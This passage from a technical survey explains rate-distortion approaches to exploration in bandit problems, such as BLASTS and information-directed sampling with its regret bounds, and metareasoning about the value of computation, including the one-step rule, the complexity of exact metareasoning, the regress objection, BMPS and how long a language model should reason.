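The designer expresses a preference between bits and losses through one number, $\beta$. The agent looks for the target that minimises

$$I(\mathcal{E}; \tilde A) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[(\bar r(A^*) - \bar r(\tilde A))^2\right],$$

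where $\bar r$ is an arm's average payout and $A^*$ is the best arm. Of the three targets in the table, the last is the cheapest for $\beta$ below about 3.5, the block for $\beta$ up to about 700, and the best arm beyond that. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues also describe the reverse approach, in which the designer sets a limit on bits and the agent finds the smallest loss it can achieve within that limit.

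### How the agent computes its target

The algorithm is called BLASTS, short for Blahut-Arimoto Satisficing Thompson Sampling. Before every pull it goes through these steps.

1. Draw a number of possible environments from the agent's current beliefs.
2. For each environment $e$ and arm $a$, calculate the squared loss $d(a, e)$ from pulling that arm.
3. Give every arm the same probability of being the target in every environment.
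4. Calculate each arm's average probability $q(a)$ over the sampled environments, then set its new probability in each environment in proportion to $q(a)\, 2^{-\beta d(a,e)}$. Repeat until the probabilities settle.
5. Pick one of the sampled environments at random, draw an arm from its target probabilities, and pull it.
6. Update the agent's beliefs on the result and start again.

Step 4 is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, a standard method from 1972. The factor $q(a)$ favours arms that are acceptable in many environments, which saves bits, and the other factor penalises arms that lose too much in this one. Arumugam and Van Roy state the rule with powers of $e$, but found powers of two numerically more stable.

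In the example with blocks, every arm has the same average probability by symmetry, so one round of step 4 is enough if the agent considers all 1,024 environments.

| $\beta$ | Target is the best arm | Target is another arm in its block | Target is outside the block | Rate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 21.9% | 77.9% | 0.05 bits | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 98.4% | 0% | 3.0 bits | 0.10 |
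| 1,000 | 89.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 8.7 bits | 0.01 |

As $\beta$ approaches zero the agent pulls arms at random, and as it grows without limit the algorithm becomes ordinary Thompson sampling.

Recomputing the target makes a difference once the agent has found the right block. Satisficing Thompson sampling with a tolerance of 0.1 then pulls the first arm in the block forever. BLASTS with $\beta = 100$ keeps trying arms throughout the block. It loses nothing, since every arm there gives a reward of at least 0.9, and it eventually finds the one that gives a reward of 1. The agent now knows the best arm, so targeting it requires no further bits, and the next target it computes is that arm.

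### The regret bound

Arumugam and Van Roy rule out the possibility that an agent keeps changing its target and never finishes learning anything. Their argument tracks the quantity that the agent minimises. Each pull lowers the expected value of this quantity by the number of bits the pull reveals about the current target, and switching to a better target can only lower it further. The quantity never falls below zero, so the total information the agent gathers about its successive targets cannot, on average, exceed the starting value. In the example with $\beta = 100$, the starting value is about 4 bits.

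The proof also needs a constant $\Gamma$, an upper limit on the squared shortfall in reward per unit of information gained. If $\beta = T/\Gamma$, the expected regret over $T$ pulls is at most

$$2\sqrt{\Gamma\, T\, I(\mathcal{E}; \tilde A)} + 2T\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the root-mean-square loss from following the target $\tilde A$. The first term is the cost of learning the target and the second is the cost of settling for it. The bound holds for every possible target, so the designer doesn't have to know which one makes it smallest.

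Arumugam, Ho and colleagues prove a similar bound without the factors of 2, for an agent that is given the tolerated distortion instead of $\beta$. They set $\Gamma$ to half the number of arms and measure information in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). For the example, the bound guarantees the following maximum losses.

| Number of pulls | Aiming for the best arm | Aiming for its block |
|---|---|---|
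| 10,000 | 5,957 points | 4,259 points |
| 100,000 | 18,839 points | 20,279 points |
| 1,000,000 | 59,573 points | 132,238 points |

Targeting the block gives the better guarantee up to about 73,000 pulls. Beyond that, the remaining seven bits are worth learning. These figures are very loose, since either agent in this example would find the right block within eight pulls. The bound depends on the number of arms and ignores how much one arm reveals about the others.

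### Experiments with bandits

Arumugam and Van Roy compared BLASTS with Thompson sampling on bandits with 50 and 250 independent arms, averaging the results over ten runs. Before each pull, BLASTS drew 64 environments and ran at most 100 rounds of the iteration. With a small $\beta$, BLASTS did little better than chance. With intermediate values, it often settled on a good arm sooner than it could have found the best one.

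With some values of $\beta$, the agent found the best arm faster than Thompson sampling did. Arumugam and Van Roy suggest that this happens when the tolerated loss is smaller than the gap between the best arm and the second best. The target then still leads to the best arm but takes fewer bits to learn.

A designer would have to find such a value in advance, though. Later tests by Arumugam, Ho and colleagues tried a wide range of $\beta$ with only ten arms, and every value up to 100 produced losses that kept growing in proportion to time. A value of 100 works well in the example with blocks, so a $\beta$ that suits one problem can do badly on another.

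Arumugam and Van Roy also tried adjusting $\beta$ during learning, setting it to the inverse of the estimated squared regret per bit. The agent then chooses a more ambitious target when it can gain information with little regret. With 50 arms, this clearly helped when each pull earned either one point or nothing, but helped only marginally when rewards followed a bell curve.

The small sample of environments distorts the calculation, because 64 equally weighted samples can never produce a rate above 6 bits, whereas identifying the best of 250 equally promising arms takes almost 8. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) gives a formula for a sufficient number of samples. For the example with blocks, the formula gives about 800 billion as enough to be 95 percent sure of estimating the rate to within one bit. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but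 the formula is little help in choosing a number.

The computed targets gave a better balance of bits and losses than the hand-made targets of satisficing Thompson sampling, on bandits with 50 arms and later with 1,000.

### Choosing actions for what they reveal

BLASTS shares a weakness with Thompson sampling, which never reads the sign that gives the number of the rewarding door. Arumugam and Van Roy's second paper therefore combines computed targets with *information-directed sampling*, a rule that Russo and Van Roy had proposed earlier. It chooses actions to minimise

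$$\frac{(\text{expected loss of reward})^2}{\text{expected bits gained about the target}}.$$

With 100 doors, opening one at random loses 0.99 points on average and gains 0.08 bits, a ratio of about 12. Reading the sign loses a full point but gains 6.6 bits, a ratio of 0.15, so the agent reads the sign. Unlike BayesExp, it ignores the sign that lists the wall colours, because that sign reveals nothing about which door to open.

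In tests with 50 arms, the new agent improved on BLASTS, especially when $\beta$ was large. But computed targets brought only small gains over information-directed sampling aimed at the best arm when rewards were 0 or 1, and none when rewards were normally distributed. An easier target may therefore help less in finding the best arm when the agent explores efficiently. Arumugam and Van Roy note that their agents started with well-calibrated beliefs, and that computed targets might help more when beliefs are poorly calibrated.

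### Targets for problems with many steps

In a bandit problem, a pull doesn't affect the outcomes of later pulls. In problems where actions do affect later outcomes, the natural target would be a whole policy, but Arumugam and Van Roy left how to compute one to future work. The main obstacle is the number of policies. With two actions and two possible responses at each step, a policy for 100 steps has to specify an action for each of about $10^{30}$ sequences of responses.

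*On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) surveys a different approach, in which the target is a simplified model of the environment. The environment is a Markov decision process, and the agent interacts with it for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. The distortion is the largest squared difference between an action's value in the true model and its value in the simplified one, where both values assume that the agent acts optimally afterwards.

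Suppose a display in the corridor shows one of 65,536 fixed patterns, and the agent doesn't know which. Learning the pattern takes 16 bits. A model that leaves out the pattern gives each action the same value as a model that includes it, so the agent can drop the display from its target without loss. MC-AIXI-CTW can't do this because it tries to predict everything it sees.

The expected regret of an agent that learns such a model is at most

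$$\sqrt{\bar\Gamma K\, \mathcal{R}(D)} + 2K(H+1)\sqrt{D},$$

where $\bar\Gamma$ again limits the squared regret per unit of information. The second term grows quickly with the length of an episode. With ten steps, keeping it below one point per episode requires a model whose values are accurate to within about 0.045. The approach also assumes that the agent can work out the optimal policy for any model, which Arumugam, Ho and colleagues consider implausible in large environments.

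Several 2026 papers use the same theory without solving the learning problem. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* defines a "rate-regret function" with plain regret as the distortion and obtains the same exponential form for the best recommendations. *Subjective Distortion* lets the reward depend on the agent's past actions, but assumes that an ideal source supplies all the information at the start. It therefore limits what an agent could do with a given number of bits, but doesn't show how the agent could collect them.

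*Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), a paper on consumer behaviour, describes a standard result about which quantities should get no bits. Suppose a consumer tracks three independent prices with variances of 16, 4 and 0.5 and wants the smallest total squared error. With 3 bits available, the best division is 2 bits for the first price, 1 for the second and none for the third. The third price gets no bits until more than 4 are available.

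### What a universal agent could use

AIXI keeps every program that fits its history and doesn't try to limit what it learns. Rate-distortion theory would give a universal agent a principled reason not to learn most of its world. Arumugam and Van Roy note that identifying a complex environment can take infinitely many bits. But an agent with four possible actions never needs more than 2 bits to name the best next one, however many programs it is considering.

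None of these papers appears to extend the method to the universal prior. The most general definitions, by Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, allow each observation to depend on the whole history, as it does for AIXI. But to apply them, an agent would have to draw programs from the universal posterior and work out the best behaviour in each, and no machine can do either exactly. The theory also does not count computation, although with 250 arms BLASTS may update 1.6 million probabilities before a single pull.

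Choosing a good target also requires reasonable beliefs. Suppose a dogmatic prior makes the agent 99 percent sure that leaving the corridor would end all reward. Staying put then looks like an excellent target, because it takes no bits to learn and the agent expects to lose at most 0.005 points per action by it, so the agent would conclude that the rooms behind the doors are not worth learning about.

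## Metareasoning and the value of a computation

BLASTS takes into account the bits an agent has to learn but not the calculations behind each pull. *Metareasoning*, or reasoning about what to compute, takes those calculations into account too. A metareasoning agent performs a computation only if it expects the improvement in its decision to outweigh the resources the computation uses. AIXItl makes no such comparison, since it gives every admitted program the same time limit in every cycle. A learning-progress scheduler does respond to results, but its choices are based on how fast a skill is improving, whether or not the improvement will change what the agent does.

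### Computations as actions

People seem to choose their computations well. Garry Kasparov lost to the chess computer Deep Blue by only 3.5 to 2.5, although he evaluated about three positions per second and it evaluated 200 million. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) attributes this efficiency to people being very selective about when to think and what to think about.

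The idea of giving machines the same selectivity dates from 1968. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) credits J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good with independently proposing to choose computations by how much they should improve the final decision. Good wanted to use this to control search in chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea further between 1988 and 1991, and applied it to the board game Othello. They treat a computation as an action whose benefit is a better choice of what to do in the world and whose drawback may be the time it takes.

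Suppose action A is worth 5 points and action B is worth either 0 or 8, with equal odds. The agent can find out which, for example by simulating B. If it doesn't, it takes A for 5 points, because B averages only 4. If it does, it takes B when B is worth 8 and A otherwise, for an average of 6.5 points. Finding out is therefore worth 1.5 points. If the calculation reduces the agent's score by 0.2 points, the net gain is 1.3.

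All of this value comes from the chance that the agent will change its mind. If A were worth 9, the agent would take A whatever it found out about B, so the calculation would be worth nothing, even though B would be just as uncertain. The calculation is worth the most, 2 points, when A is worth 4 and the two actions look equally good.

Hay and colleagues state the general problem as a Markov decision process whose states are the agent's beliefs. In each state the agent either performs another computation, which costs something and changes its beliefs, or stops and takes the action that now looks best. Write $b$ for the current belief, $\mu_i(b)$ for the expected value of action $i$, and $b'$ for the belief after computation $c$. The best the agent can expect is

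$$V(b) = \max\Big\{\max_i \mu_i(b),\ \max_c \big(\mathbb{E}[V(b')] - \mathrm{cost}(c)\big)\Big\}.$$

The *value of computation* compares computing with acting at once:

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c, b) = \mathbb{E}[V(b')] - \mathrm{cost}(c) - \max_i \mu_i(b).$$

The agent performs the computation with the highest value and stops computing when no computation has a value above zero. Because $V(b')$ includes the option of computing further, a computation's value includes the benefit of later computations it makes possible.

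### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

To calculate $V(b')$, the agent must also plan every later computation. Russell and Wefald avoided this by assuming that the next computation will be the last. This *one-step rule* gives the right answer for A and B above, but it can fail when the agent needs two results to change its decision.

Now suppose A is worth 6.5 points and B is worth 4 points for each head in two fair coin tosses. The coins have already landed, and the agent can compute how each one fell.

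| What the agent finds out | What it then does | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Takes A | 6.5 | 0 |
| One coin | Takes A either way | 6.5 | 0 |
| Both coins | Takes B after two heads, otherwise A | 6.875 | 0.375 |

After one head, B is worth 6 on average, still less than A. Learning either coin alone is therefore worth nothing, and the one-step rule stops at once. A better plan is to compute the first coin, then the second only if the first is a head. This takes 1.5 computations on average, so it beats stopping at once whenever each computation lowers the score by less than 0.25 points.

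Callaway and colleagues give a more practical example, in which an emergency manager has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. Evacuating a city costs 1 unit, and failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits costs 20. Before any simulation, the manager gives each city a 10 percent chance of heavy damage, so not evacuating has an expected cost of 2 units and evacuation is better. In their model, one simulation that shows no damage lowers the chance to 5 percent, which makes the expected costs of the two choices equal. A second such simulation lowers it to 3.3 percent, and not evacuating then saves an expected third of a unit. The one-step rule therefore gives the first simulation no value, although two simulations of the same city are together worth about 0.29 units.

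Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends computing, the optimal policy computes too, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. They also show that stopping is safe when the rule recommends it both now and in every belief the agent could reach by computing further. The coin example doesn't meet this condition because the rule would recommend a second computation after a head. As with the strategic student, looking one step ahead is enough if returns always diminish.

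Their *blinkered* policy is less short-sighted. It considers any number of computations, provided they all concern the same action. It solves the coin example, since both coins concern B, but it can still miss a pair of computations about different actions. Suppose one action is worth 5 or 9 and another 2 or 6, each with equal odds. The first is better on average, and learning either value alone would not change the choice. Learning both would change it a quarter of the time, when the first is worth 5 and the second 6, but the blinkered policy gives this pair of computations no value.

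### Which computation comes first, and when to stop

A simple metareasoner might score each possible computation and always perform the one with the highest score. For some bandit problems, an optimal rule of this kind exists, in which each machine's score depends only on that machine. Hay and colleagues show that such a rule need not exist for computations. In their example, one action is worth −1.5 or 1.5, a second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third has a known value. Finding out either uncertain value reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2.

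| Value of the third action | Net gain if the agent examines the first action first | Net gain if it examines the second action first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The agent can learn nothing more about the third action, but that action's value determines which of the other two the agent should examine first.

The value of *perfect information*, meaning the gain from learning everything without penalty, also limits how much computing is worthwhile. Under the optimal policy, the expected number of computations is at most this value divided by the penalty for one computation. If perfect information is worth 1.5 points and each computation subtracts 0.1, the optimal policy performs at most 15 computations on average.

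This limits the average but not every case. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, both equally likely. Each simulation of the second action shifts the odds between those two rates by a factor of two. If the penalty for each simulation makes the agent stop once successes and failures differ by two, each pair of simulations has a 4 in 9 chance of returning it to even odds (the paper gives 1 in 3). The agent will still be undecided after 20 simulations about once in 3,300 times, and no number of simulations is certain to be enough.

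MC-AIXI-CTW chooses its simulations with a formula from bandit theory. Hay and colleagues object to this use of bandit formulas. Each pull of a real slot machine wins or loses money, so a gambler has reason to avoid bad machines, but simulating a bad action usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one. A bandit formula still neglects actions that currently look bad, even when a few more simulations could change the agent's choice. It also has no stopping rule, so designers have to set the number of simulations themselves, as they did for MC-AIXI-CTW.

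Hay and colleagues replaced the bandit formula in a Go program with an estimate of the value of information, but only for choosing which first move to simulate. Their program stopped early when further simulation seemed worth too little, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small 9 × 9 board with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 percent of its games against the original. It did best with intermediate budgets, because stopping early led to poor moves when there were too few simulations, and saving simulations gained little when there were very many.

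### Exact metareasoning is intractable

Finding the optimal policy means working backwards through every belief the agent could reach. If each simulation ends in success or failure and the agent can run up to 24, there are 20,475 possible records of successes and failures for two actions, 131 million for five and 1.8 trillion for ten.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty in general. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* examines three cases that most real systems would have to handle.

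- Dividing time among algorithms that work on different problems, each of which can be stopped early, is NP-complete. No known method solves every such problem in a time that stays practical as the problems grow.
- Dividing time among the actions an agent has to choose from is at least as hard, even if evaluating any single action is extremely simple.
- Choosing a limited number of computations or observations to find out the state of the world is PSPACE-hard, and most computer scientists believe that such problems are harder still.

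*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives a milder result for an agent that improves its plan with a fixed, efficient planning algorithm. This agent's metareasoning problem can be solved efficiently, but ordinary planning problems can be converted into metareasoning problems, so deciding how to plan is about as hard as planning.

### The regress objection

These results sharpen an older objection. Choosing which computation to perform also takes computation, and the agent should presumably decide how much to spend on that choice. Suppose that deciding on a computation takes as long as performing it, that deciding how to decide takes just as long, and so on for ten levels of deciding. The agent then has one eleventh of its time left for the original problem.

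People do stop deliberating at some point. Lin argues in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that the real task is to explain why stopping there is rational.

The statistician Leonard Savage raised a related puzzle in 1967. Standard decision theory assumes that people know every logical consequence of what they know. A person betting on a remote digit of π for a \$1 prize would therefore have to work it out, even if this cost \$5 and knowing the digit was worth only 90 cents more than a random guess. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox.

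Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that the regress can end. In one of his examples, a person can take \$100 or a bet that pays \$200 if a 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The person can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. They can also test the number, or first buy a book of algorithms to find a good test. Each added option brings new uncertainty and new ways to resolve it. Lipman proves that if one keeps extending the list of options, possibly continuing after infinitely many steps, it eventually includes every way of better evaluating the options already on it. The regress ends there, and the person picks the option that looks best.

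In Lipman's account, the theorist, not the person, works through this sequence. His proof shows that a theory of limited rationality can be consistent. But no machine could search his list of options, so a designer still needs another way to end the regress.

One way is to build in a quick rule that the agent doesn't have to justify. The one-step rule can serve this purpose. It sometimes stops computation too early, but if applying it takes a thousandth as long as the computations it chooses, it uses only about 0.1 percent of the agent's time. *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* reports that when reasoning uses substantial resources, spending some of them on deciding how to solve a problem can be worthwhile. Its test program, Protos, monitors its own progress to decide when to stop computing and act.

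Another way is to work out the rule beforehand. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, propose analysing records of past problem solving offline, giving more weight to the problems the system expects to meet, so that it can apply the results quickly when time is short.

Under Russell's idea of *bounded optimality*, the designer chooses the agent's whole program, including any metareasoning it does. A finite machine can run only finitely many programs, as Russell (2017) points out in *Defining Intelligence*, so one program, or a small group of equivalent ones, does better than all the others in a given class of environments. The designer should aim for such a program, and however much time it spends on metareasoning is the right amount for that machine.

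A best program always exists under this definition, but finding it may be infeasible. There are $2^{100}$ candidate programs for a machine with only 100 bits of program memory. The definition also requires a class of environments and a way to weight them, so a designer who uses the universal prior still has to choose a universal computer.

*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* discusses a philosophical version of the same reply, in which an action is rational if a rational process of deliberation produced it. The agent then doesn't have to evaluate the process each time it acts.

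### Learning the rule in advance

Callaway and colleagues made the second reply practical with a method called Bayesian metalevel policy search (BMPS). It exploits the fact that the benefit of computing, before costs, usually lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate. The lower one is the value of one more computation. The upper one is the value of perfect information. With many unknowns the upper one can be far too high, so BMPS also uses the value of perfect information about only the unknowns that matter for the computation in question. It estimates

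$$\widehat{\mathrm{VOC}}(c,b) = w_1\,\mathrm{VOI}_1(c,b) + w_2\,\mathrm{VPI}(b) + w_3\,\mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}}(c,b) - w_4\,\mathrm{cost}(c),$$

where the three information terms appear in the order just described. The first three weights add up to one. The fourth is at least one, because a computation may lead to others that also have costs.

In the coin example, the first information term is 0 and the second is 0.375. If each has a weight of one half and a computation carries a penalty of 0.1, the estimate for the first coin is $0.1875 - 0.1 = 0.0875$, so the agent computes it. After a head it computes the second coin, and after a tail it stops, which is optimal. BMPS finds the weights by trying different values on many practice problems and keeping those with the best average results.

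The first of three tests was about when to stop deliberating. The agent had to predict one of two outcomes, earning 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. It could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a penalty for each. BMPS came within 5.2 percent of the best possible score at every penalty tested, and beat the one-step rule by 20 percent on average. As the penalty grew, the value of a single computation became the only information term that mattered, which makes sense if only one computation is worth its penalty.

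In the second test, the agent had to divide its simulations among two to five actions. In the third, it had to plan a route through a branching tree, and could accept a penalty to reveal the reward at any point. The table shows average scores after subtracting the penalty for computing.

| Method | Choosing among actions | Planning, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.660 | too slow to compute for the larger trees |
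| BMPS | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Neural network trained by trial and error | 0.58 | not tested |
| Computing as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

On the two smallest tree sizes, where Callaway and colleagues could compute the optimum, BMPS reached 98.4 percent of it. The last row shows how much an agent can lose by never checking whether more thinking is worthwhile. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) built on BMPS to look for planning strategies that people could use.

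These scores leave out the time BMPS needs to choose a computation, which is what the regress objection is about. The tornado problem includes that time, because the manager has only 24 hours on one supercomputer. BMPS took about 1 millisecond to choose the next city to simulate when there were 10 cities, and 3 milliseconds when there were 30. Callaway and colleagues cautiously assumed 3.6 seconds. If a simulation takes 15 minutes, the manager can then run 95 simulations instead of 96. Despite this loss, BMPS led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities.

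The comparison leaves out the training time, and this makes sense only if the manager will face many similar storms. The case also favoured metareasoning, because the simulations took far longer than choosing among them. Callaway and colleagues found that metareasoning stays useful only while this difference is large. They add that the time needed to compute the exact value of perfect information grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, and that BMPS needs an exact model of how each computation will change the agent's beliefs.

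A universal agent would have trouble with all of these conditions. It has one life in an unfamiliar world, so it may have no similar problems to practise on, and the value of perfect information is uncomputable under the universal prior.

### How long a language model should reason

A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers has to solve the stopping problem from the first test. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, and on some problem the model would be right 60 percent of the time if it answered at once, 75 percent after 500 tokens, 80 percent after 1,000 and 81 percent after 1,500. With a penalty of 0.03 points per 500 tokens, it should stop after 1,000, because the next 500 would add only 0.01 points before the penalty. With a penalty of 0.06 it should stop after 500, and with a penalty of 0.005 it should continue to at least 1,500.

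A designer can teach a model to do this by subtracting a penalty for each token from its reward during training. The model has to predict from the problem and its reasoning so far whether continuing will help. The size of the penalty determines how much accuracy it sacrifices to save time. A controller that looked only 500 tokens ahead would repeat the mistake from the coin example by giving up on problems where the first 500 tokens help only if the next 500 follow.

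### When the agent must both learn and think

Most of this work assumes that the agent already knows how its environment behaves and only has to work out what follows. Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, drop this assumption. Their agent keeps track of the state of its environment, what it has learned from its actions, and how far it has worked out the consequences of what it might do next. It can change what it has learned only by acting in the world, because computations change only its plan.

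They apply this to slot machines. If the agent has not thought ahead, it assumes that it will keep pulling whichever machine looks best and learn nothing more. One computation lets it consider what it would do after a win or a loss on a particular machine.

Suppose machine A has paid on three of five pulls and the agent has never tried machine B. The agent initially considers all payout rates equally likely, so it now estimates A's chance of paying at 4/7 and B's at 1/2. The table shows the total reward it expects from pulling each machine next.

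| Pulls left | Machine A | Machine B without thinking ahead | Machine B after one computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 1.50 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 5.71 | 5.00 | 6.07 |

With three or more pulls left, the computation leads the agent to try B, because the agent now considers that it can return to A after a loss. With two pulls left, the agent chooses A with or without the computation, so the computation is wasted.

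Godara and Alemán prove that this holds generally for their slot machines. An optimal agent computes before an action only if the computation changes that action. Otherwise, the agent should act first and compute later, because by then it will know which of the possible futures it needs to think about. This assumes that the agent loses no more by computing later than by computing now. A robot waiting safely at the kerb has good reason to plan for the traffic ahead even if the plan doesn't change its first step. The model leaves out such cases because it measures time only in actions, and Godara and Alemán accept that a more realistic version would also have to include thinking time.

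They also prove that further computation never lowers the agent's estimate of a machine's value. The agent can therefore stop computing once its highest current estimate is at least as high as the estimate every other machine would have after complete planning. These two results rule out many of the possible ways to compute, whose number otherwise grows exponentially with the number of pulls and machines.

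In tasks with two machines and up to 12 pulls, agents with a larger penalty for computing earned less reward and computed earlier. As the penalty grew, the tasks in which agents computed most shifted from those where both machines rarely gave rewards to those where both often did. Agents with a larger penalty also explored uncertain options less and repeated their choices more. Experiments have found both of these changes in people under time pressure or with other demands on their attention. Godara and Alemán take this as a sign that people exploit what they know by default and need to think to explore. The agreement is only qualitative, and other models might produce the same pattern.

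In their main results, agents could perform at most one computation before each action, though allowing several more did not change the solution. In a task with nine pulls, agents that always planned one or two steps ahead did no better than agents that never planned, and they also incurred a penalty for planning.

The optimal agents relied on information that a real agent would not have. The algorithm determines when further thinking is useless by using each machine's value under complete planning, which the agent is trying to avoid computing. Godara and Alemán say that they wanted to explain human behaviour, not to build a better method for playing slot machines.
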